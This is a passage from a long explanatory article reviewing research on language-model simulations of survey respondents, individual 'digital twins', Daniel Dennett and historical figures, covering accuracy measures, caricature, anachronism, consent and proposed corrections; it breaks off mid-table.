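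Adding details to the prompt helps only up to a point. Demographic facts improved the results, but a detail meant to keep conditions constant can become what the simulated person cares about most. When the researchers fixed the price of Coca-Cola's competitor, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, the error first fell and then rose as the researchers increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30.

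Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. "The cola costs $8" may describe a shop where cola happens to cost $8, or an experiment that sets the price at $8. The right answers differ, so no model can answer correctly in both cases from the same words. Their solution is to tell the model that the price is random and that the customer doesn't know this.

This improved accuracy for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 to 0.397. An error of 0.532 is very poor, since predicting 50% for every product and price would give an average error of at most 0.5. Fine-tuning on the survey data helped much more, reducing the error to 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 when the researchers explained the experiment during both training and testing.

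The comparison between prompts is flawed, however, because the original prompt told the model that it was a customer, whereas the new one told it that it was an expert predicting what a customer would do. Some of the improvement may therefore come from asking the model to predict a customer's behavior instead of acting as the customer. Explaining the study could also bring back the problem of hints, since researchers normally keep participants uninformed to prevent demand effects. Gui and Toubia told the model how they chose the prices but not what they expected to find, which is a sensible limit for anyone who copies the method.

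### Checks that an asker can run

The simplest check is to reverse the question. Suppose 60% of simulated residents say the county should allow the wind farm, and 65% of the same residents say the county should forbid it. At least 25% must have said yes to both. Some real people also say yes to both, so the pollster should compare that figure with human results. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole questionnaire, using a balanced index from cross-national surveys to measure the tendency to agree.

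The pollster also needs to know how much answers change for no good reason. Repeating the prompt unchanged measures random variation, and adding typing errors or shuffling the options shows the effect of changes that should hardly matter. A difference between two wordings deserves attention only if it is clearly larger than the differences found in these checks.

The pollster can vary the persona by removing one statement at a time and by presenting the same facts in another format. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study by Ye and colleagues in which changing personas from prose to a bulleted list changed cooperation rates by up to 76 percentage points. They recommend publishing the exact prompt and the rules that turned survey answers into statements, such as which ratings counted as love and hate.

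The pollster can look for unintended assumptions with Gui and Toubia's first test, which has the model fill in details the prompt leaves out. If the model puts the nearest turbine a mile from Ruth's house when the company offers $200 but a few hundred yards away when it offers $2,000, changing the offer has also changed the assumed distance.

A more demanding check uses two people with opposite expectations, a supporter and an opponent of the wind farm. Each receives the same records about the residents and writes a persona template and a question without seeing the other's. The pollster then runs all four combinations of template and question. These results are invented.

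| Simulated support for the wind farm | Supporter's question | Opponent's question |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter's personas | 64% | 58% |
| Opponent's personas | 40% | 34% |

Here the choice of facts changes the result by 24 points, and the wording changes it by 6. Reporting only one of the four figures would hide how much the result depended on who wrote the prompt. If all four agreed, the result would not depend on which of these two writers wrote the prompt, but it could still be wrong because both used the same model. Li and colleagues found a leftward drift across several models, and two opposed pollsters might both reproduce it if they let a model write the life stories. An error shared by every prompt can be detected only by comparing the results with answers from real residents.

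## How well can a model stand in for one living person?

A language model given the transcript of a two-hour interview about someone's life could answer later surveys in that person's place, as their digital twin. Twins built from such interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. In 19 later studies of twins built from long questionnaires, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.20. These figures can't be compared directly, because they measure different things and the studies asked different kinds of questions.

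### Twins built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. The interviewer followed a script from an existing research project and added its own follow-up questions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

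The 85% comes from the first version of the study, which used GPT-4o. The researchers have since repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. They compared several kinds of input, including five demographic facts (age, gender, race, party and ideology), the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, and the transcript and answers together. The model never received the answer it had to predict. The researchers also dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated something from the interview, which left 150.

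The 85% is a *normalised accuracy*, which is a simulation's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. As with ordinary accuracy, a simulation can score high by always giving the most common answer. Suppose 72% of the county's residents oppose the wind farm, and 80% of residents give the same answer again two weeks later. A simulation that always answers "oppose" has a normalised accuracy of 72/80, or 90%, although it contains no information about any particular resident.

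The table shows how much this matters for the real survey. The second column divides the average accuracies by the participants' average consistency. The last column rescales accuracy so that always guessing the most common answer scores 0% and matching the participants' consistency scores 100%.

| | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Progress from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
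| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 87% therefore means that the interview closed about half the gap between knowing nothing about the individual and matching how consistently people repeat their own answers. Predictions from demographic facts were barely better than guessing the most common answer, so nearly all of the improvement came from what participants had said about themselves.

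People's consistency isn't a true upper limit on a simulation's accuracy either. If Ruth is undecided and answers at random, choosing "oppose" 70% of the time, she gives the same answer twice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A simulation that always answers "oppose" matches her 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 121% (70% / 58%).

### Nineteen new studies

The lower figure comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Its participants came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In an earlier test on questions held back from the same dataset, digital twins had a normalised accuracy of 88%.

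Peng and colleagues invited these people to join 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or to apply for a job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person, with that person's complete record in the prompt.

They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome.

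| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. They did raise the correlation to 0.197, but that corresponds to only about 4% of the variance. Some of that correlation does not reflect knowledge of the individual. The model with no personal information still reached 0.080, because some studies gave participants different versions of a question, and the versions shifted the answers. The simulated Europeans in *Answering the persona, not the person* matched their real counterparts about as weakly.

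Accuracy can also barely change when twins get better at distinguishing people. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics predict 3 for both, while twins built from the full record predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. On the real outcome behind this example, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

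The twins were also flattened, with a smaller standard deviation than the real participants on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, but none solved these problems. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the original model at a temperature of 0.

People's own inconsistency lowers such correlations, but not enough to explain a figure as low as 0.197. Park's participants played economic games on two occasions, and individuals' choices correlated at 0.44 on average between the two. If the outcomes in the 19 studies were equally unstable, correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.197 to about 0.30 (0.197/√0.44).

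### Two kinds of correlation

A study of twins can calculate correlations in two ways. One is across questions for a single person, which measures whether the twin gives high ratings where the person does. The other is across people for a single question, which measures whether people who give high ratings have twins that do too. In this invented example, Ruth and Carl rate their support for three things from 0 to 100.

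| | Public library | Wind farm | Higher county taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Ruth's twin | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| Carl | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Carl's twin | 85 | 40 | 15 |

Each twin's ratings correlate at 0.97 with the real person's, because nearly everyone likes libraries more than taxes. But the twins show no difference between Ruth and Carl on libraries or taxes, and they rank the two in the wrong order on the wind farm.

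Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of Park's study reported correlations within people, while their own correlations compare people with one another. The revised version of Park's study reports both kinds, and the two differ greatly.

| | Within a person | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, interview | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality traits, participants' retest | 0.95 | 0.86 |
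| Economic games, demographic facts | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Economic games, interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Economic games, participants' retest | 0.90 | 0.44 |

In the games, participants decided how much money to share, entrust to a stranger or pay into a common pool. Given only demographic facts, the model could predict which games draw larger amounts from people in general, which was enough to produce a correlation of 0.56. It could barely predict which participants were more generous than others.

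The direction of the correlation doesn't explain everything, though. On the General Social Survey, interview-based simulations reached correlations across people of 0.57 for questions with ordered answers and 0.65 for yes-or-no questions. These figures estimate the correlation between underlying leanings, which tends to be higher than an ordinary correlation, but they are still well above 0.20.

The kinds of questions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The General Social Survey covers circumstances and long-standing attitudes, many of which come up when people describe their lives. The 19 studies often asked people to react to something new, such as an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. Park's participants also had to act instead of describing themselves in the economic games, where the interview produced a correlation of only 0.11. So the two studies' results roughly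 agree for behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The model may matter too, since Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than any of the models in the 19 studies, but nobody has tested it on those studies.

Familiar tests can also make a twin look more accurate than it is. In one of the new studies, real people tended to keep whichever option was preselected. The twins did not show this tendency in a newly designed task but showed it strongly in a classic version, whose results were probably in the model's training text.

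The studies disagree more directly about stereotyping. Peng and colleagues found that twins with the full record gave answers closer to those of demographic twins (an average distance of 0.132 of the scale) than to those of the real people (0.252). This comparison is somewhat unfair, because two good guesses about a person will usually resemble each other more than either resembles a real answer, which also depends on the person's mood and chance. But Park and colleagues got a different result in a similar test when the model had enough information. Simulations given both the interview and the survey answers matched the real person on 73% of questions and the demographic simulation on 69%. With the interview alone, the figures were 69% and 72%, so these simulations were slightly closer to the demographic simulation.

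The studies' findings also differ on whose answers a twin predicts best. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the revised interview study, the least educated and poorest participants were again the hardest to predict, but they also changed their own answers most over two weeks, and the gaps in accuracy between groups were no larger than the gaps in consistency. Among ideological groups, moderates were the hardest for the interview-based simulations to predict.

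### What the interview adds

Park and colleagues tested which parts of an interview are useful. When they randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the full transcript with a list of facts lowered accuracy to 68.7%. A person's way of speaking therefore contributed little to these predictions, and a much shorter interview might do nearly as well.

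Some of the accuracy comes from finding answers already stated in the interviews. Even after the researchers removed the near-duplicates, the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

This helps explain why the benefit depends on the subject. The next table shows agreement between simulations and people as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

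| | Demographic facts | Interview | Other survey answers | Both | Participants' retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Health, happiness and identity | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Political attitudes and vote | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The wind farm question is political, and the interview helped much less with political questions than with facts about people's lives. The pollster would probably learn more from Ruth's answers to related survey questions. But the simulations given survey answers had an advantage, because the researchers withheld only the answers the model had to predict. When the model predicted a person's view of sex before marriage, for instance, it already had that person's view of sex between teenagers.

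On the economic games, none of the added information made predictions more accurate. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, 0.27 with demographic facts, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everyone. Without any personal information, the model sent half of its money to a stranger, and the simulations stayed close to that default however much information they had. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If Ruth describes herself as someone who puts her neighbours first, that may be weak evidence of whether she would accept a payment from the wind company.

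A pollster could also predict Ruth's answer by asking other people the same question. The researchers trained a standard prediction program on participants' demographic facts, their other survey answers and their answers to the target question. It needed about 200 people's answers to each question to become as accurate as the interview-based simulations, which needed none. With about 840 people's answers it reached 72.6%, matching the simulations that used both interviews and surveys. An interview is therefore most useful when the pollster has many questions for the same person and no survey that already covers them.

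When run twice, the interview-based simulations repeated 96% of their survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs. So asking Ruth's twin again won't reveal how uncertain its answer is. Asking it for probabilities works better. The researchers had the model state how likely each answer was for 200 participants, and these probabilities were close to the real frequencies. Compared with a forecast that uses the sample's answer shares as everyone's probabilities, the model's squared error was 3% lower with demographic facts, 21% lower with the interview, and 28% lower with the interview and survey answers together. If the twin gives "oppose" a probability of 0.6, the pollster can at least see that the answer is uncertain.

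Outsiders can't fully check these results because the interviews are private. Five of the eleven researchers founded or hold shares in companies that build such simulations. They say the design, data collection and first analyses came before those companies existed, but the revision came afterwards. The comparisons that use survey answers were not part of the original registered plan.

### When more context exaggerates

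More information about a person can also push a simulation towards caricature. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American presidential election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to posts that the real people had replied to. In one condition, the model received only the person's political leaning (Democratic, Republican or neither). In the other, it received the person's nickname, profile text and a sample of earlier posts. A program labelled each reply as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

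When DeepSeek played Republican users, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican if it had only the label, compared with 95% if it had their earlier posts. For users who leaned neither way, adding the posts cut the share of neutral replies from 71% to 13%, making the simulated users more partisan than the real ones. The posts also led to more toxic language and too many partisan hashtags and emojis. The models exaggerated both sides, the right more than the left. Nudo and colleagues call this *generative exaggeration*. The larger Gemini model was a partial exception, because it was strongly partisan with the label alone and kept a sizeable share of neutral replies when it had the posts.

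The interview study found the opposite effect. With demographic facts alone, the average strength of the correlation between simulated people's attitudes and their ideology was 0.57. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered it to 0.38, closer to the 0.26 found among the participants. The difference may come from the source of the information, since posts about an election show people at their most partisan, while a life story also covers childhood, work and family. Free-text replies can also include slogans, which multiple-choice answers can't. Neither study tested these explanations. If they are right, a twin of Ruth built from her angriest Facebook comments would probably be a poor guide to her vote on a wind farm.

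A simulation can therefore seem more authentic as it becomes less accurate. The earlier posts brought the models' vocabulary closer to the real users', which would make a single reply more believable. Someone who read only a few replies would also miss some faults. In small samples, the models' vocabulary was more varied than people's, and its repetitiveness appeared only when the researchers pooled many posts.

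Readers who judge whether a text sounds like someone compare it with their own image of that person, so a caricature can convince them. An imitation full of a politician's favourite phrases might even sound more genuine than a cautious statement written by staff, though the politician may never have held the opinion the imitation expresses. To find out whether Ruth's twin is accurate, the pollster has to ask them both new questions and check whether the twin's answers predict Ruth's better than her neighbours' answers do.

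## What do models of thinkers and the dead capture?

Ruth has published nothing, but a well-known author may leave enough text to train a model on. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and artificial intelligence for half a century, gave permission for an early model of this kind. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on his works and tested whether readers could tell its answers from his.

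### The Dennett experiment

Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, including whether human beings have free will and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. The model answered each question four times, and the researchers used those four answers without selecting the best. Participants then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| | Participants | Correct |
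|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary online participants | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine answers more often than Dennett's.

The 51% figure somewhat overstates how convincing the model was, because the experts were choosing between Dennett's answer and four machine answers. They chose each machine answer about 12% of the time on average. If they had compared Dennett's answer with just one typical machine answer, and their relative preferences had stayed the same, they would have chosen his about 81% of the time (51/63).

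The question of whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs misled the experts most. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* quotes Dennett's answer and one from the model. Dennett said that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. The model's answer was that some robots already have beliefs, such as those that Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT "are now building". This sounds like Dennett, but it points towards a different conclusion from his, and the remark about Brooks's group fits the 1990s, when Dennett worked with them, much better than 2022.

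### Sounding like someone and agreeing with them

The experiment measured whether readers could recognise Dennett's answers, not whether he agreed with the model's. A machine answer can fool every expert while stating a view he rejects. Readers can also identify an answer as the model's because it is clumsily written, even if it states his view correctly.

Dennett thought most of the machine answers were pretty good. He told Vice that a few were nonsense or got nothing about his views right, and that a few of the best "say something I would sign on to". He didn't say how many were in either group. To measure agreement, he would have had to accept or reject each of the forty machine answers. He could have done this because he was alive, which Strasser gave as a reason for choosing him over Immanuel Kant, the subject of an earlier version of the model. Dennett died in April 2024, so nobody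 can now run this test on a newer model of him.

For a dead author, researchers have to compare the model's answers with what the author wrote. *Beyond Profile* (2025) does this for Lu Xun, a Chinese writer who died in 1936, and scores style and content separately so that a good imitation of his prose can't hide a mistake about his opinions. But each passage records only one thing he said, and he might have accepted other answers too.

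### Predicting an author's later work

A harder test is to hold back some of an author's work and see whether a model can anticipate it. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected papers by 217 prominent AI researchers and ran their main tests on 100 of them. They held back each researcher's papers on their most recent topic, which typically appeared about two years after the others. Models had to reason through the new problem as that researcher would. Another model then scored, from 1 to 5, how closely the result matched the real paper.

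| Papers included in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 3.41 | 3.48 | 3.64 |
| Another researcher's | 2.94 | 3.19 | 3.27 | 3.49 |
| The author's, on earlier topics | 3.13 | 3.33 | 3.42 | 3.62 |
| The author's, on the new topic | 3.44 | 3.59 | 3.59 | 3.72 |

Gu and colleagues conclude from the second and third rows that models can imitate individual researchers. The first row weakens that conclusion. All four models scored slightly higher with no papers than with the author's earlier ones, so part of the difference between the second and third rows must come from the wrong researcher's papers lowering the scores. The models' training text may also have included the later papers, which would make the earlier ones look less useful than they are.

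Three doctoral students judged the attempts GPT-5.1 made when it had the earlier papers. They classed 51% as simple imitation of the author's past research, 38% as failed attempts to reason like the author, 9% as unrelated to the author's thinking, and only 2% as successful. The students agreed only moderately with one another, but the low success rate matches the scores in the table.

With the two smaller models, Gu and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on an author's works with putting those works in the prompt, as systems that retrieve relevant passages do. In the next table, word overlap measures how many words the model's text shares with the author's real paper.

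| | Word overlap, Llama | Word overlap, Qwen | Match in content, Llama | Match in content, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier papers in the prompt | 24.1 | 22.1 | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| Fine-tuning for each author separately | 22.5 | 23.4 | 3.21 | 3.43 |
| Fine-tuning one model on all authors | 28.0 | 27.2 | 3.03 | 2.99 |

Fine-tuning for each author gave slightly better content than the prompt did, but hardly better than using no information about the author. The model trained on all the authors matched their vocabulary best but their content worst, so a reader who judged by wording would have preferred its texts.

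### When the author changes their mind

Gu and colleagues also scored whether each simulation kept to the author's established habits, such as avoiding methods the author had criticised. They assume that a person's way of thinking stays stable. That may hold for most careers, but an author who now supports a method she once criticised would lose points for stating her current opinion.

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson is a good test case. In 1982 he published an argument about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn something new. Jackson concluded that *physicalism*, the view that everything is physical, is false. By 2003 he had changed his mind and was defending physicalism against his own argument, which philosophers still teach under his name.

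Suppose a model's training text contains 400 passages about Jackson's view. The numbers are invented.

| | Jackson rejects physicalism | Jackson accepts physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Passages by Jackson | 60 | 20 |
| Passages by other people | 290 | 30 |

When simulating Jackson, a model that reproduces these proportions will output a rejection of physicalism 88% of the time (350/400). Using only his own writings lowers the figure to 75% (60/80). The correct figure is 100% for the Jackson of 1982 and 0% for the Jackson of 2003, so neither mixture describes him at any point in his career.

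The example combines two problems. First, an author's works can express different views from different years, and fine-tuning on undated text merges them. Giving the model the date and the relevant essay would help, because Jackson announced his change of mind in print. Second, commentators write far more about a famous argument than its author does, and fine-tuning on the author's own words doesn't remove what the model learned earlier from theirs. GPT-3's original training text probably included many summaries of Dennett by his critics and admirers, and a reader can't tell which of the model's sentences came from them.

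Published work also includes only some of what an author thinks. A philosopher may privately doubt an argument for years while defending it in print, so a model built from the publications of those years would sound more certain than the person was. Gu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, because discussion with colleagues, revision and the conventions of the field had shaped the introductions they used.

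Predicting Jackson's reversal from only his earlier writings would also be a demanding test for a model. Today's models can't be tested this way because their training text already records the reversal.

### Models that know only the past

The same hindsight affects any simulation of someone long dead. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. A model playing a diplomat in 1910 might never mention the First World War but still treat the European alliances as an obvious danger.

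One way to look for this problem is to use claims that the person would have believed but that are now known to be false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) does this with simulations of ten historical figures, and compares these claims with false ones the figures would have rejected. The comparison distinguishes a model that has taken on a figure's beliefs from one that has only become less accurate.

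A more radical solution is to train a model only on old texts. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They also tried to keep modern language out of its assistant training. Every answer in that training used only words from a particular old document, apart from common words such as "the" and "this".

Some later knowledge still got in. The library records sometimes dated a journal by the year it first appeared, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter, and the model produced information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Such leaks were rare, at most 0.6% of later events even by a lenient standard, but the test could detect only facts. Luo and colleagues point out that later social values may also have leaked in, and that these are much harder to find.

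The model's poor recall of events from its own period was a larger problem. The best version correctly explained and dated only 6% of the pre-1913 events that the researchers asked about. Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, got 35% right. However, the events came from Wikipedia and included only those that a modern model could answer questions about. Some may have seemed unimportant to people at the time.

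### Writing as someone from the past

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Most of the questions describe a type of speaker, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s, but some name an author. One asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist and historian, would have answered in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay made his recommendations. A British commission's report of 1882 credited Macaulay. A model that repeats the commission's view may sound right for the period while giving Basu a view he opposed.

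The next table shows two scores out of 100. The first measures how well passages and dialogue suit the speaker and the situation. Real passages average 90 on this score. The second measures how closely the style resembles authentic historical prose.

| | Suits the speaker | Authentic style |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, given the wrong speaker or date | 54.3 | 26.9 |
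| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 53.8 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.0 | 11.9 |
| Talkie-1930, with assistant training | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Recent general-purpose models wrote much more suitable answers than Talkie did. But GPT-5.4 scored 54.3 even when the researchers gave it the wrong speaker or date, so a model can get much of its score without reflecting the particular person. Differences in the first column also exaggerate what readers would notice, because a human reader would prefer the answer of a model with a ten-point lead only about 55% of the time.

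Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 transformed its style and raised the first score by about ten points, but its score for filling gaps in historical passages fell from 65.6 to 38.9. As with the AI researchers' papers, convincing language was poor evidence that the model had captured anything else.

Underwood and colleagues also measured which answers a model assigned the highest probability, without having it write anything. Talkie did best on this test. On questions that call for a passage in a particular voice, it rated the authentic passage most probable 25% of the time, compared with 8% to 15% for the models trained on modern text. But each question had three to seven wrong answers, so Talkie may have done little better than guessing.

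The strongest models still produced caricatures. They could usually write in the style of the right decade, but they exaggerated the differences between the past and the present. They filled dialogue with "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have used them, and they made female characters excessively pious.

An earlier paper, *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025), found that fine-tuned imitations of period prose fooled an automated judge but not human readers, and tentatively concluded that reliable simulation might require training on period text from the start. *Chronologic* suggests an alternative. Reasoning models shown their own poor answers beside authentic ones rejected their own 71% to 84% of the time. A model trained on both old and modern text may therefore learn to correct its own anachronisms, while one trained only on old text lacks the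 information to recognise them.

Neither approach can recover the views of people who left no writing. About 98% of the training text in Luo and colleagues' model came from books in Harvard's library, and Underwood and colleagues warn that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. A nurse in rural Ohio in 1880 would appear in such books mainly through other people's descriptions, so a simulation would probably misportray her. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model trained on pre-modern Chinese texts, reproduces views on gender, ethnicity and social rank that are offensive today, but softening them would make it a worse guide to its sources.

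### Consent and the dead

Dennett agreed to the model of himself under conditions. The researchers promised not to publish any of its text without his consent, and they didn't let the public use it. Strasser told Vice that building a replica of someone without asking would be ethically wrong. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender warned that such machines could harm the people they fool and the people they impersonate.

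Dennett went further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (May 2023). According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he wanted to outlaw both creating fake people and passing them on. He also called for hidden markings like those on banknotes, and severe penalties for anyone who removed them. The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* conjectures, partly from his memoir, that his experience with the model contributed to his alarm.

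Some philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought Dennett's essay conflicted with his own theory of mind. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does, so a convincing chatbot might have beliefs. Others replied that he had never held that everything with beliefs is a person, and that he could consistently object to machines passing as human. The second reading fits better because the essay is about deception. On that reading, an unlabelled chatbot would be counterfeit even if it gave Dennett's exact opinions.

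Private people rarely leave instructions about being simulated after death. In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road-rage confrontation in Arizona. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him introduced itself as a recreation, addressed Horcasitas and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the words, and software supplied the face and voice. The judge praised the video and said he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, one year more than the prosecutors had requested.

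Wales had a reasonable case for the video. Courts already let relatives speak about a victim at sentencing, she had known her brother all his life, and the likeness wasn't presented as a recording. She also said she had not forgiven Horcasitas herself, which suggests she was trying to express her brother's view, not her own. But Pelkey never agreed to the video and never said those words. Horcasitas's lawyer said an appeal court would probably consider whether the judge had relied on the video improperly. A familiar face speaking in the first person may also be more persuasive than a sister reading the same text aloud, though the video adds no evidence of what Pelkey thought.

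The court at least knew who had written the statement. Suppose Ruth dies before the county votes on the wind farm, and her son has a model write a letter to the commissioners from her old emails. If he signs it himself and explains why he thinks she would have opposed the turbines, the commissioners can ask him about the ridge, the neighbour's story and whether she had been having second thoughts. They would have no one to question about the letter's claims if it carried Ruth's name instead.

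## Which corrections work, and what do they leave out?

Pollsters can try to correct for the way simulations flatten and caricature people. The table lists the main corrections in order of how much information they add about real people, starting with those that add none.

| Correction | What it adds | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature, instructions to be diverse | Nothing | Wrong averages, and dissent that changes with every run |
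| Names in place of labels | Nothing | Identities that no name conveys |
| Asking for a group's percentages | Nothing | No individual respondents |
| Life stories and profiles written by a model | Invented description | The model's own assumptions about people |
| Interviews with the person | True description | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations |
| Fine-tuning on survey percentages | Groups' answers to other questions | Unrealistic combinations of views |
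| Training on whole questionnaires | Individuals' answers to many questions | Errors about particular people |
| Statistical correction | A sample's answers to the same question | The simulated people themselves |

### Changing the settings or the task

A temperature T above 1 does the opposite of sharpening by raising each answer's probability to the power 1/T. Suppose 70% of people like Ruth oppose the wind farm, but the model gives "oppose" a probability of 95%. A temperature of 3.5 would lower that to the correct 70%. But on another question, where the model's 70% is already correct, the same temperature would lower it to 56%. No temperature can correct a wrong majority, because the most probable answer remains the most probable.

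Bang and colleagues surveyed simulated people twice and found that the added disagreement also doesn't last. And when a model is instructed to be diverse, the model's output determines how much people disagree and about what, which is what the pollster wanted to find out.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, using names instead of identity labels improved simulations of some groups more than others. Names also can't convey some identities, such as having impaired vision.

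A more promising change is to have the model describe the group (estimation) instead of playing its members (emulation). Suppose a chatbot has learned that 70% of older rural Republicans oppose wind farms and 30% support them. When it plays one of them, it may answer "oppose" every time, because that is its best guess about any one person. Its estimate of the group's percentages would include the 30% who support wind farms.

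*Distributional prompting* asks a model what percentage of a group would give each answer, instead of asking it to answer as a member of the group. Hullman and colleagues list it among the common repairs and credit it to Meister and colleagues, and tuned models did better with it on *SimBench*. The benefit should be smaller for models whose probabilities are still spread out across the answers, since a researcher can read the percentages directly from those probabilities. The percentages a model reports may contain the same stereotypes as a role-played answer, and they describe one question at a time, so they can't show which views go together.

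### Adding description

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) replaces lists of traits with life stories. A model writes many stories in reply to an open request such as "Tell me about yourself". The researchers then ask each character demographic questions, select a group that matches the population they want to study, and give those characters the survey.

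The reported results can closely approximate those from humans. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) found that a single request didn't reliably produce longer stories. It replaced the request with an interview of several questions, in which another model checks the answers for consistency. Base models write these stories because they retain the voices of many different authors.

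The selection step gives the sample the right number of rural Republicans, but it doesn't ensure that the invented ones think like real ones. Li and colleagues found that simulated votes moved left as models wrote more of each persona. By contrast, interviews with real people greatly improved predictions of survey answers in the study by Park and colleagues.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more detail makes personas more distinct. The researchers started with age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and personal background. Each persona answered the same questions about advertising, web design and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations over the answers and measured the distance between each pair of personas.

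| Average distance between personas | Age and gender | + education | + decision style | + background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
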